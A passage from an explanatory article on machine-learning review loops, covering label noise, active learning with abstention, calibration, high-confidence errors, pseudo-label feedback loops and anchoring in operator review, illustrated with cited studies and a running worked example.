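The damage can be repaired if the right cut-off can be found. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with gamma-ray telescope data, points out that a model can still learn to rank items correctly from such labels, and that only the cut-off is hard to find. In the example above, the new model gives a pair with p = 0.50 a score of 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.40, so lowering its cut-off to 0.40 restores the original decisions. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for a simple neural network and reports that ignoring the shift could lower its performance.

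The condition is that the company knows α and β, or at least knows that they differ. Poyiadzi and colleagues consider the rates hard to estimate directly and propose testing only whether the two differ. Experts pick out a few items that are equally likely to belong to either class. A model trained on labels that are wrong at the same rate in both classes should score those items at about 0.50, while the cautious operators' labels would bring the scores down to 0.40. If the difference from 0.50 is too large for chance, the rates differ. The test works for logistic regression, a simple model that scores an item by a weighted sum of its features. Poyiadzi and colleagues admit that suitable items may be hard to find. A company with a review queue might find them more easily than most, since it already collects cases that its operators find hard.

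### Errors that cluster

Both formulas assume that the error rates are the same for every item, or for every item in a class, which is never quite true in a review loop. In the running example, 15% of the labels on routed cases are wrong, compared with 2.5% on accepted cases, and operators' errors are presumably spread unevenly within the queue too.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that the formula for $\tilde p$ still holds for each item when the rates α and β vary from item to item. But in that case, a single adjusted cut-off can't undo the shift for every item.

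Even labelling errors that favour neither class can do harm if they cluster. Diochnos describes a model called Massart noise, in which each item has its own probability of a wrong label, always below one half. The correct class is still the more likely label for every item, so the ideal boundary doesn't move. But the more likely an item is to be mislabelled, the less the classifier's mistake on it counts in training. By the same arithmetic as before, misclassifying an item whose label is wrong with probability ρ adds only 1 − 2ρ to the classifier's expected disagreement with the labels.

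Suppose one candidate classifier is wrong on 4% of all items, all of them hard items with a 40% label error rate, and another is wrong on 2% of items, all of them correctly labeled. The first classifier's mistakes add 4% × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8 points of disagreement with the labels, and the second's add 2 points. Training will therefore favor the first, although it makes twice as many mistakes. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data could avoid both sets of mistakes, but a more limited one will tend to get the hard cases wrong, which are the cases the company was paying operators to improve.

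Diochnos also gives an extreme example in which an attacker chooses which labels to change. The items fall into groups, and the classifier has to give every item in a group the same class. The attacker picks groups that hold 10% of all items and changes slightly more than half of the labels in each. Changing just over 5% of all labels in this way makes the trained classifier wrong on 10% of the items.

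The company's batch also has 5% wrong labels, although operators aren't attackers and real classifiers rarely work in such rigid groups. A large enough training set would make these errors almost harmless if they were scattered at random, but if they clustered as in Diochnos's example, the new model's error rate could exceed the old one's 8%.

If operators split 60 to 40 on a type of case and the majority is right, the model can therefore still learn the right answer, but it needs many labels to do so. A misreading that all the operators share is worse than this visible disagreement, because the model will learn it. Pseudo-labels carry a similar risk. Diochnos notes that an earlier model can be wrong more than half of the time in some parts of the data, and there the next model will learn its errors however many of its predictions the company collects.

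### What an honest "don't know" is worth

Routing uncertain items to operators probably makes the clustering of wrong labels worse. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* assumes, in its method for deciding who should label which item, that uncertain items are mislabeled more often. If so, a system that selects those items will also collect more wrong labels.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study this problem in its simplest form. Items lie on a line from 0 to 1, everything above some unknown point is positive, and the learner has to find that point by requesting labels for items it chooses. If every label is correct, each one can halve the interval that contains the point, so locating it to within 0.01 takes about six or seven labels.

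Now suppose the labeller knows the answer less often as items get closer to the boundary. At a distance of 0.01, for example, the labeller knows it only 1% of the time. A labeller in that position can do one of two things.

- One guesses. Half of the guesses are right, so the answers are correct 50.5% of the time, and the learner has to pick out a one-point excess of right answers over wrong ones. This takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 questions.
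- Another admits to not knowing. The learner waits for a real answer, which takes about 1/0.01 = 100 questions, and can trust it when it comes.

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Both labellers know the same amount. The figures differ because one labeller guesses where the other abstains, and only the guesses can mislead the learner.

Abstentions can even reveal where the boundary is. The algorithm of Yan and colleagues repeatedly queries the labeller at three points, a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along the remaining interval. If the labeller abstains significantly more often at the midpoint than at the first quarter point, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It doesn't need the labeller's error rate in advance. When the abstention rate rises steeply enough towards the boundary,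 the algorithm could use the abstentions alone and still do about as well as any method can.

The last condition matters because a labeller who abstains on 68% of items everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 gives no clue to where in that range the boundary lies, so the learner has to fall back on the noisy labels. The analysis also assumes that the learner can query any item and get an independent answer each time, whereas an operator who sees the same pair of listings again may remember the first answer. The hundredfold saving therefore won't carry over to a real review queue, but the reason for it still applies. If the interface forces operators to choose between "duplicate" and "different", they will guess when they are unsure, and nobody can separate those guesses from the informed answers afterwards.

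### Paying for coin flips

Some cases would remain a problem even if every operator were careful and honest. Suppose that 51% of the pairs of listings that look a certain way are duplicates and 49% are not, and that nothing in the listings distinguishes the duplicates from the rest. Choosing the wrong class for these pairs only raises the classifier's error rate on them from 49% to 51%, but finding out which class is more common takes on the order of 10,000 labels.

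A system that sends uncertain items to operators will keep requesting labels for them. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, call this behaviour "noise-seeking". They consider all methods that request a label whenever they haven't yet determined which side of 0.5 an item's probability is on. They prove that, for any sufficiently large labelling budget B, there is a problem on which all such methods are left with an avoidable error of at least the order of 1/B. These methods waste labels on items where the answer hardly matters and neglect others where it does.

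Their remedy is to let the classifier abstain. (In the work of Yan and colleagues it was the labeller who abstained.) The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each item's probability of being positive and treats the item in one of three ways:

1. If the whole range lies on one side of 0.5, it predicts that class and asks for no label.
2. If the whole range lies close to 0.5, for example between 0.49 and 0.51, it abstains and asks for no label.
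3. Otherwise it requests a label.

An abstention counts as slightly less than half an error, 0.49 in this example. With this scoring, the number of labels the algorithm needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the excess error the user will tolerate. Ordinary active learning can't achieve that in general. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) extended the approach to neural networks.

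Zhu and Nowak prove that a bad case exists for every large budget by constructing one. Their proof doesn't show how often a real queue resembles these cases. That presumably depends on how many of the routed cases are truly ambiguous rather than just unfamiliar to the classifier.

### Uy's experiment

Theory thus gives several reasons to expect trouble from labelling uncertain cases, but no estimate of how much. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) measured it in simulation, and separated two reasons why uncertainty sampling, or labelling the items the model is least sure about, might do badly. It might collect more wrong labels, or wrong labels near the boundary might do more harm than the same number elsewhere. Getting better labels for hard cases should help if the first explanation is true, but if the second is true, the selection rule itself is at fault.

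Uy used three public two-class datasets, covering 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes, and 19,020 events from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope, where the task is to separate gamma rays from background. In each trial, a logistic regression model started with 20 correct labels and received five more labels at a time until it had 120. The new labels were for items chosen either at random or because the model was least certain about them. Uy repeated every comparison with 100 random seeds.

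The added labels had an average error rate between 0 and 30%. In one version, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with the difficulty of the item. To measure difficulty, Uy trained a separate model, a random forest, on the correct labels and gave each item the value

$$d = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

where p is the forest's probability for the positive class. The value is 1 for an item on the forest's boundary and 0 for one it is sure about. Uy then raised or lowered each item's error probability in proportion to d, keeping the average unchanged and every individual probability below 45%.

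The main measure was balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy on the two classes) over the whole run from 20 to 120 labels. With perfect labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.77 points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on the telescope data. In a longer run on the tumours, its lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 points with 400.

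Wrong labels reduced this lead in some conditions, but uncertainty sampling stayed ahead on average over the run on all three datasets, with both kinds of noise, at error rates up to 30%. The closest to an exception was at the end of the tumour runs with the heaviest difficulty-based noise, where uncertainty sampling was 0.24 points behind with 120 labels, though the confidence interval for the difference included zero (−1.33 to 0.91).

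On the tumour data, uncertainty sampling started with a lead of 1.77 points. Errors concentrated on hard items cut that lead by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random errors did, at every error rate from 2.5% to 20%. On the banknote and telescope data, Uy found no reliable difference between the two kinds of error at any error rate.

To separate the two explanations, Uy ran a third set of trials with random errors, at a rate chosen so that uncertainty sampling would collect as many wrong labels, on average, as it had under difficulty-based noise. If errors near the boundary were more harmful in themselves, the model should still have done worse under difficulty-based noise. It did not reliably do worse, and on the telescope data it did better, by 1.38 points at an error rate of 10% and 1.89 points at 15%. Uy has no explanation for this.

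The experiment counts against the common intuition that a wrong label near the boundary is always worse than one elsewhere. It does not show that only the number of errors matters, because the matching held on average and only at 120 labels. On the tumours there were also hints of extra harm at the two lowest error rates, though these were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

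### A better score and a worse ranking

Uncertainty sampling can cause problems for a review loop even when no labels are wrong. With 120 correct labels from the telescope data, it improved balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but made the model worse at ranking events. Average precision, which is high when the true positives are at the top of the list, fell by 2.21 points.

Uy also counted how many real gamma rays the model could find while wrongly accepting only a small share of the background. This is the measure that matters to astronomers because, according to the dataset's documentation, accepting background is the worse mistake.

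| Share of background accepted | Change in gamma rays found (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3.20 |
| 2% | −5.19 |
| 5% | −8.31 |
| 10% | −9.23 |

One likely reason is that training on uncertain items helps a model locate its boundary but teaches it little about items far from it. A review loop depends on those distant items, because the company accepts predictions with high scores and needs them to be right. A model retrained mainly on uncertain cases could make better decisions at the 0.50 cut-off and still leave the company with fewer cases that it can safely accept. Moving the cut-off, which corrects for lopsided noise, would not help, because the ranking has become worse. Uy saw the reversal on one dataset and didn't test its cause, so the result is a reason to check both measures but doesn't establish a general rule.

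### How far these results carry

Conditions in Uy's simulation are easier than in a real review loop in several ways. It starts with 20 labels that are known to be correct, while a company that has been retraining on its operators' entries for a year may have none. A formula generates the wrong labels. Neither version of the noise is designed to favour one class, so the experiment provides little evidence about cautious operators who shift the boundary. The model is simple and learns only from the labels it requested, with no pseudo-labels. Uy used random sampling as the comparison and did not test whether a retrained model would beat one already in use, or what happens over many rounds of deployment.

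*FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) reports much worse results on a harder task. A simulated annotator searched large image collections for one class at a time, such as a single species of bird, starting from one positive and one negative example. With perfect labels, uncertainty sampling reached an F1 of 0.765 on aerial photographs, 0.848 on birds and 0.704 on aircraft. When 30% of the labels were randomly wrong, it kept only 22%, 5% and 7% of those scores. A method that selected the most likely positives for labelling kept between 35% and 68%. Rostami and Goodwin suggest, but did not test, that wrong labels do most damage near the boundary. Uy's matched trials did not support that idea.

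The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Uy measured uncertainty sampling's lead over random sampling, while Rostami and Goodwin measured how much its own performance fell. With 10% of labels wrong, uncertainty sampling still beat random sampling on all five of Rostami and Goodwin's image collections. On birds, for example, its F1 was 0.403 against 0.070 for random sampling, though wrong labels had hurt both methods badly.

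The rarity of the classes probably explains much of the damage. In Uy's datasets, between 37% and 65% of the items were positive. In a collection of 200 bird species in similar numbers, each species makes up about 0.5% of the images. If an annotator labels 1,000 randomly drawn images and gets 10% of them wrong, about 4 or 5 pictures of the target species will have a positive label, and so will about 100 pictures of other birds, so only about 4% of the positive labels will be correct. For at least half of them to be correct, the annotator could mislabel no more than about one in 200 of the other birds. Uncertainty sampling selects a higher share of positives than a random draw, but it starts from the same imbalance.

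## Confident errors that no operator sees

In the running example, the company uses 8,000 predictions a week without review, and 200 of them are wrong. Operators review only the other 2,000 cases, so nobody finds the 200 errors unless a customer complains.

A wrong prediction with a score above the review threshold is a high-confidence error. Researchers also call these errors "unknown unknowns", as in Google Research's 2021 article *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. Some are to be expected when operators don't review every prediction. Others come from a fault in the classifier and are more worrying, because retraining can entrench them. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many errors to expect at each score.

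### Calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its predictions with a confidence score of p are correct with probability p, for every value of p:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat P$ the confidence score. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) point out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes errors at every score below 1. For example, one in five of its predictions with a score of 0.80 should be wrong. The company's 200 errors may therefore be expected, since a calibrated classifier will get 2.5% of the accepted cases wrong if their average score is 0.975.

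Many classifiers fall short of this standard, including most modern neural networks. The usual summary of the shortfall is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts the predictions into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

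Suppose the company's review threshold is 0.80 and its 10,000 predictions fall into three bins. The scores are invented, but the error counts match the running example.

| Confidence score | Items | Average score | Accuracy | Errors the scores imply | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 640 | 600 |
| 0.80 to 0.97 | 2,000 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 160 | 110 |
| Above 0.97 | 6,000 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 30 | 90 |

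Among its most confident predictions, the classifier makes 90 errors when its scores imply 30, but the average hides this because the gap is only one percentage point. The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.020 + 0.2 × 0.025 + 0.6 × 0.010 = 0.015, which looks excellent. Across all the accepted cases, the scores imply 190 errors and there are 200. Bennette and colleagues use the ratio of actual to implied errors, here 3, to distinguish overconfidence from errors already expected from the scores.

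Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that best fits a validation set. With T = 2, a two-class prediction's score of 0.99 drops to about 0.91. Scaling can bring the scores closer to the actual accuracy on average, but it can't fix the problem in the table above, where one group's scores are too high and another's too low. With two classes, it also leaves the items in the same order, so a company that always reviews the lowest-scoring 20% would review the same cases as before and miss the same errors.

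### Unfamiliar inputs

Good calibration on one set of data doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) studied two factory systems that classify products as good or defective. One inspects the print on popsicle sticks and the other inspects glass bottles. They applied temperature scaling to both models and chose the lowest threshold at which each reached an F1 of 95% on validation data. They then applied those thresholds to images from periods when the models were performing badly in production.

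| | Share of images accepted | Wrong predictions among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Popsicle sticks, validation | 91% | 3.6% |
| Popsicle sticks, production | 82% | 20% |
| Glass bottles, validation | 96% | 4.0% |
| Glass bottles, production | 96% | 32% |

Damage to the printer's ink dispenser had smudged the popsicle prints. In the bottle factory, the lighting had changed and a new type of defect had appeared. The bottle classifier became wrong about a third of the time, but it would have sent no more images to a human than before. The threshold for bottles was only 0.58, on a scale that starts at 0.50, so a higher threshold would probably have sent some of these errors to a human. The threshold for popsicle sticks was a more typical 0.79.

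A confidence score can fail like this because it doesn't measure how familiar an item is. In logistic regression, for example, the score depends on which side of the decision boundary an item is on and how far away it is. An item that resembles nothing in the training data can be far from the boundary and so get a score close to 1.

Engineers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from ambiguous items, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of similar training examples. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty in which nothing in photographs of healthcare workers shows whether they are doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the workers are nurses, the best possible score is 0.67, and more photographs won't raise it.

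A well-calibrated confidence score reflects an item's ambiguity well, but it can completely fail to reflect the classifier's lack of knowledge. Some unfamiliar items that an operator could easily label will therefore be accepted without review.

### Wrong patterns

A classifier can also be confidently wrong because it has learned the wrong rule. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in these pictures, so the classifier may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label every white dog a cat with high confidence.

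Reviewing low-scoring cases can reveal signs of such a pattern, but not how far it extends. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023) used a model to read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census, with a reported accuracy of 97%. Seven reviewers then checked 90,000 codes, mostly ones with scores below 0.65, and corrected 62.8% of them. When the model was wrong, it tended to predict common codes, and it misread some rare ones every time. For example, it usually read 324 as 224, 334 or another similar-looking number.

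The reviewers did not check the other 2.2 million codes. If 97% of those are right, about 66,000 are wrong, more than the roughly 56,500 that the reviewers corrected. The project required that automatic transcription introduce no systematic errors, but reviewing only the doubtful codes couldn't establish that the unchecked ones met this requirement. The bias towards common codes may well be weaker among confident predictions, but it could also be the reason some of them had high confidence.

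### Searching for confident errors

The simplest way to find such errors is to pay people to look for them. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned this search into a game, described in full in *Beat the Machine* (2015). According to *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018), players submitted web pages that they thought would fool a hate-speech classifier. They earned money for mistakes the classifier made with high confidence, and the payment rule encouraged them to find varied ones. They could submit pages from anywhere on the web, including kinds the company had never collected.

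Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search within a company's own data. Their method concentrates on one class where false positives are costly:

1. It takes all the items that the classifier has confidently assigned to that class.
2. It groups items that have similar features and similar scores, and gives each group a short description, such as "white fur".
3. A person labels one item from each group.
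4. After that, the method repeatedly picks the most promising group and has the person label a random item from it. A group is promising if it has yielded many errors so far or if the person has checked few of its items.

The last step is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each error found counts as 1, minus an amount for the labelling effort. The method gives older results less weight because removing errors from a group changes its error rate.

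It assumes that the errors cluster, as the white dogs do, and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without useful features no method can beat a blind search.

Maurer and Bennette object to how researchers in this area typically measured success, which was to count any error with a score above 0.65 in a two-class problem. Since 30% of predictions with a score of 0.70 should be wrong, a search can find many such errors without revealing anything about the classifier's faults. Maurer and Bennette also tested a later search method, by Bansal and Weld, on four datasets. By that method's own measure of success, it did worse than checking the least confident items first.

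Their alternative gives a reward of log(1/(1 − c)) for finding an error with a confidence score of c, which is 1.2 at 0.70 and 4.6 at 0.99. In their tests, a model trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books was most overconfident at the higher scores, as was a cat-and-dog classifier trained without black cats. The other two classifiers were most overconfident at relatively low scores, where an ordinary review queue would catch many of the errors. How much a company loses by reviewing only uncertain cases therefore depends on the classifier, and the company can't find out from those cases alone.

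Bennette and colleagues measured how much they had to alter each image before the prediction changed, and compared that with the usual amount for images with the same confidence score. An unusually small amount suggests that the prediction depends on fragile features. When they checked those images first, they found errors at a higher rate than the scores implied.

### Redirecting a fixed review budget

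Every search uses reviews that could have gone to uncertain cases. In the running example, reviewers find an error in 30% of routed cases but in only 2.5% of randomly chosen accepted cases. A search therefore has to find errors much more often than random checking does to correct as many errors as the reviews it replaces, although it only has to match the least productive part of the existing queue.

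*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether a search can find confident errors. Its classifiers label network traffic records as benign or as attacks, and each test includes a type of attack absent from training. Reviewers can check 10% of the records, and in the baseline they check the least confident predictions first.

PairAudit looks for records whose predictions don't fit with those of their neighbours, meaning records linked to them by time, protocol or the like. Some mismatches are normal. A shared server can be harmless even though many of the devices connected to it are infected. The method therefore learns which patterns are usual for records with given features, and flags the unusual ones. It then decides whether to change the queue:

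1. It proposes replacing up to a third of the queue with flagged records from outside it, starting with those that the classifier calls benign.
2. It pairs each newcomer with a record that it would replace, and reviewers label both members of a few randomly chosen pairs.
3. If the results give at least a 95% probability that the remaining swaps will correct more errors than they give up, it makes them. If the probability is below 5%, it keeps the old queue. In between, reviewers label more pairs, up to a limit.

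All of these labels count towards the budget. The comparison below includes Trust Score, an older method that ranks items by how close they are to known examples of the predicted class.

| Dataset and unseen attack | Reviews | Errors corrected, least confident first | Trust Score | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 201 | 328 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,984 | 1,887 |
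| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 399 | 781 |
| TON, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 550 | 463 |

PairAudit beat the ordinary queue on all four tasks, and Trust Score beat PairAudit on two. On the third task, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on familiar traffic. The paired check proved useful in a separate test on a network of physics co-authors, where making the proposed swaps without checking would have lost 257 of 1,120 corrections. PairAudit rejected the swaps after 66 labels and lost 23 corrections.

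These results probably overstate how well the approach works, because Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Still, the method gained 59 corrections from 1,370 reviews on a dataset where unseen attacks made up only 1% of the records, so it can be useful even when new attacks are rare. Tao and Jiang did not retrain their classifiers. A company that did would also gain training examples of mistakes that might never appear among its uncertain cases.

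### What 24 clean checks can show

A team that finds no errors in a quick check of its confident predictions may want to skip the search. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes such a check. The researchers needed reference data on 23 clinical-trial protocols, such as each trial's endpoints and eligibility criteria. For each item, a language model chose or combined the best of three candidate answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts split the 40 least confident outputs between them and confirmed 35. Both then reviewed 24 outputs drawn at random from the rest and confirmed all 24.

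This is an extraction task rather than classification, but the arithmetic is the same. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in 24 random outputs is $(1-p)^{24}$. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

The 24 random outputs contained no errors, but that is still consistent with an error rate of about 12%. The low-confidence outputs had an error rate of 12.5% (5 of 40), so the sample doesn't firmly establish that the random outputs were more accurate. If the five errors had been scattered by chance among all 64 reviewed outputs, there would still have been a 9% probability that none fell among the 24 random ones.

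In the running example, an error rate of 12% would mean about 940 errors a week among the accepted cases, not 200. At the true rate of 2.5%, more than half of random samples of 24 would contain no errors. A random audit, in which people label items regardless of their scores, is the right kind of check, but it needs a sample much larger than 24.

### Confident errors as training labels

So far, these errors have produced 200 wrong outputs a week. If the company retrains the classifier on its accepted cases, those outputs also become wrong pseudo-labels.

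The effect of a wrong pseudo-label depends on whether the company continues to train the same network or trains a new one from scratch. With the usual classification loss, the adjustment from each example is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the example's label. If the company continues to train the same network, a pseudo-label with a score of 0.99 produces an adjustment of only 0.01. The correct label would have produced one of 0.99 in the opposite direction, so the main harm is the missing correction. A new network starts with no preference for the wrong class, so the wrong label initially counts as much as any other.

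Pseudo-labels also discard the uncertainty in the classifier's scores. Suppose nurses make up 90% of the people in a certain kind of photograph, and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives each photograph a score of 0.90 for "nurse". Every pseudo-label is then "nurse", so a model trained only on those labels would learn a probability of 1.00 and become overconfident.

In *Evaluation of two semi-supervised learning methods and their combination for automatic classification*, Nakamura, Ida and colleagues (2022) found that the gains from retraining a network on its confident predictions did not last. The network sorted images of bone-marrow cells into 17 classes, starting from 25 labelled images of each. In every round, it labelled new images, and those with a score of at least 0.99 were added to the training set. Accuracy rose from 0.816 after the first round to 0.840 after the third, then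 fell back to 0.816 after the tenth.

The rise and fall in accuracy may be partly chance, since it amounts to 19 more correct answers on 800 images and then 19 fewer. In the main experiment, three networks trained on the same 425 starting images had accuracies between 0.809 and 0.835, a wider spread than the rise. The safer conclusion is that ten rounds of unchecked pseudo-labels brought no lasting gain.

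Nakamura and colleagues blamed wrong pseudo-labels, so they had people confirm or correct each confident label before it entered the training set and leave out images they found hard to judge. With this change, accuracy after ten rounds was 0.898.

| Method | Training images after 25 rounds | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People check confident predictions | 40,518 | 0.944 |
| People label uncertain images | 3,682 | 0.941 |
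| Both | 47,843 | 0.976 |

Labelling the uncertain images gave almost the same accuracy with a tenth of the data, which supports the ordinary review queue. But combining both methods worked best, so the confident predictions were worth checking too, at least for a team able to review tens of thousands of them.

### When training on predictions helps

Retraining on a model's own predictions can help when the original labels are very noisy, as Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. They train a simple linear classifier on noisy labels, replace all the training labels with the classifier's predictions, and train again.

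This works because the first round of training averages out random errors. If the classes are well separated, the classifier will be right about many mislabeled items, especially those far from the boundary. Its predictions are then more accurate than the labels it learned from, so they make a better training set. In one illustration with well-separated classes, accuracy rose from 89% to 97.7%. When the classes were closer together, with the same amount of noise, accuracy did not improve.

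The proof requires all of the following:

- There are two classes, and a linear boundary separates them perfectly with some room to spare.
- Each label is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the item and of the other labels.
- p is close to one half, so the labels are only slightly better than coin flips.
- The number of training items n is neither too small nor too large. For items with d features, ignoring constants and the spread of the data, it lies between

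$$\frac{d}{(1-2p)^2}\log\frac{d}{(1-2p)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d^2}{(1-2p)^2}$$

With 100 features and 40% of labels wrong, the range is roughly 20,000 to 250,000 items. Das and colleagues suspect that the upper limit comes only from their method of proof. The reason for the lower limit is clearer, since with too few items the first classifier is no more accurate than the labels.

These are sufficient conditions, and retraining also helped in messier experiments. Das and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels they had deliberately scrambled, as a company might do to protect privacy. On a dataset with ten classes, one setting left only 33% of the labels correct. The first model's predictions for the same images were 59% correct, and retraining on them raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on images where the prediction matched the scrambled label raised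 it to 63.8%. The labels on those images were 76% correct, because two sources that err independently seldom give the same wrong answer.

The company's confident errors, the 200 wrong pseudo-labels, come from the model itself and probably follow a pattern. The model may therefore not be able to average them away as it can the noise in the proof, which comes from outside the model and has no connection with the items. If the classifier calls every white dog a cat, its predictions alone won't reveal the mistake. The agreement check can't catch it either, because an accepted case has no second label to compare with the prediction.

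### A limit on how far bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto ask how bad this can get if it continues. In their setting, each round adds m examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the latest model to the training set, then trains a new model on the full set. They track one statistic of the model's predictions, such as the share of animals it labels as dogs, and measure bias as the distance between that statistic and its true value.

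Their result depends on a quantity δ, the calibration error. This is not the calibration of confidence scores. It is the most by which a model's predictions can differ, on this summary, from the labels the model trained on. If a training set is 50% dogs and the model predicts 52% dogs, the error is two points. Provided that δ doesn't grow as the training set does, the model's bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

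however many rounds there are. A short calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the training labels have a bias of B. The model adds at most δ, so its own labels have a bias of at most B + δ, while the new human labels have none. The bias stops growing when the mixture of new labels is no more biased than the old training set:

$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(B + \delta), \qquad \text{so} \quad B = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

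The model's bias is then B + δ, which equals the bound. The more human labels there are, the less the bias can grow.

With 2,000 operator labels and 8,000 pseudo-labels a week, the factor is 10,000/2,000 = 5. Taori and Hashimoto tested the same proportion on synthetic images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points, and its accuracy improved by 1.6 points because it had more data. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4.

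Results were much worse in a second experiment, where the task was to describe what people in photographs were doing and who they were. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto tracked, 70% of the people were labelled female, but the first model predicted female for 90%. Multiplying this calibration error of about 20 points by a factor of 5 gives a bound of 100 points, which doesn't limit the bias. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female 97% of the time. Even with equal numbers of human and model labels, it reached 95%.

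The company can't rely on the bound, however small its δ, because the proof assumes that people label items drawn at random from the whole stream, and the company's operators label only the uncertain ones. There may be no human labels at all for items that look like the accepted cases, and then m is zero for those items and the factor is infinite. In the calculation above, each round can add as much as δ to the bias of the new labels. Nothing reduces that bias, because the operators' two thousand careful labels are for uncertain animals and not for the white dogs that the classifier confidently labels "cat".

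That removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the bias will grow. Operator labels can shift the boundary, and the classifier's confidence in some of its errors may then drop below the threshold, so that they reach an operator in the next round. This depends on whether the doubtful cases have anything in common with the confident errors. A few grey dogs in the queue might be enough to make the classifier rely less on colour.

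### Filtering out risky predictions

A company that can't check its pseudo-labels can try to keep the worst ones out of the training set. Abbassi and colleagues added a second filter to the confidence threshold in their factory systems. A neural network compresses each image into 64 numbers that describe its content, and a histogram summarises its colours and brightness. An anomaly detector trained on the original images then rejects any new image whose description is too unusual. They tuned the detector on artificially altered images to accept mild blurring or brightening and reject severe changes.

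On the production images, 59% of the popsicle sticks and 37% of the bottles passed both filters. About 15% of the pseudo-labels that passed were wrong in each case. The abstract's figure of less than 9% is a share of all production images, including the rejected ones. Abbassi and colleagues then retrained each classifier with and without the filters:

| | F1 on original validation data | F1 on production data |
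|---|---|---|
| Popsicle sticks, original model | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| Retrained on all predictions | 91.7% | 48.8% |
| Retrained on filtered predictions | 88.0% | 59.7% |
| Glass bottles, original model | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Retrained on all predictions | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Retrained on filtered predictions | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Unfiltered pseudo-labels made the bottle classifier much worse, but filtering them produced a small gain. The popsicle classifier improved by 14 points on production data but lost 5 points on the original data, despite the abstract's claim that the method doesn't compromise those results. The production scores may be somewhat inflated because the test set included the images used for retraining. There were only 356 production images of popsicle sticks and 455 of bottles, so small differences mean little.

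The filters might be more useful for deciding which images people should review. On its own, the confidence threshold would have sent operators 30% of the popsicle errors and 7% of the bottle errors. Sending them everything that either filter rejected would have raised these shares to 63% and 83%. This would have been a lot of work, since operators would have had to review 41% of the popsicle images and 63% of the bottle images. But the rejected images included most of the bottles with the new defect, and Abbassi and colleagues concede that retraining on filtered predictions can't teach a classifier to recognise a defect unlike those it was trained on.

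## When the model's errors come back as operator labels

A confident error can become a training label without anyone looking at it. Errors in the cases routed to operators can also enter the training set if the operators don't correct them.

Many review screens show the prediction and ask the operator to confirm or change it. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how a suggestion changes the task. The operator first decides whether the suggested class is right, and considers the other classes only if it seems wrong. A plausible wrong prediction can pass this test even if the operator would never have chosen that class without the suggestion.

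### What a confirmation is worth

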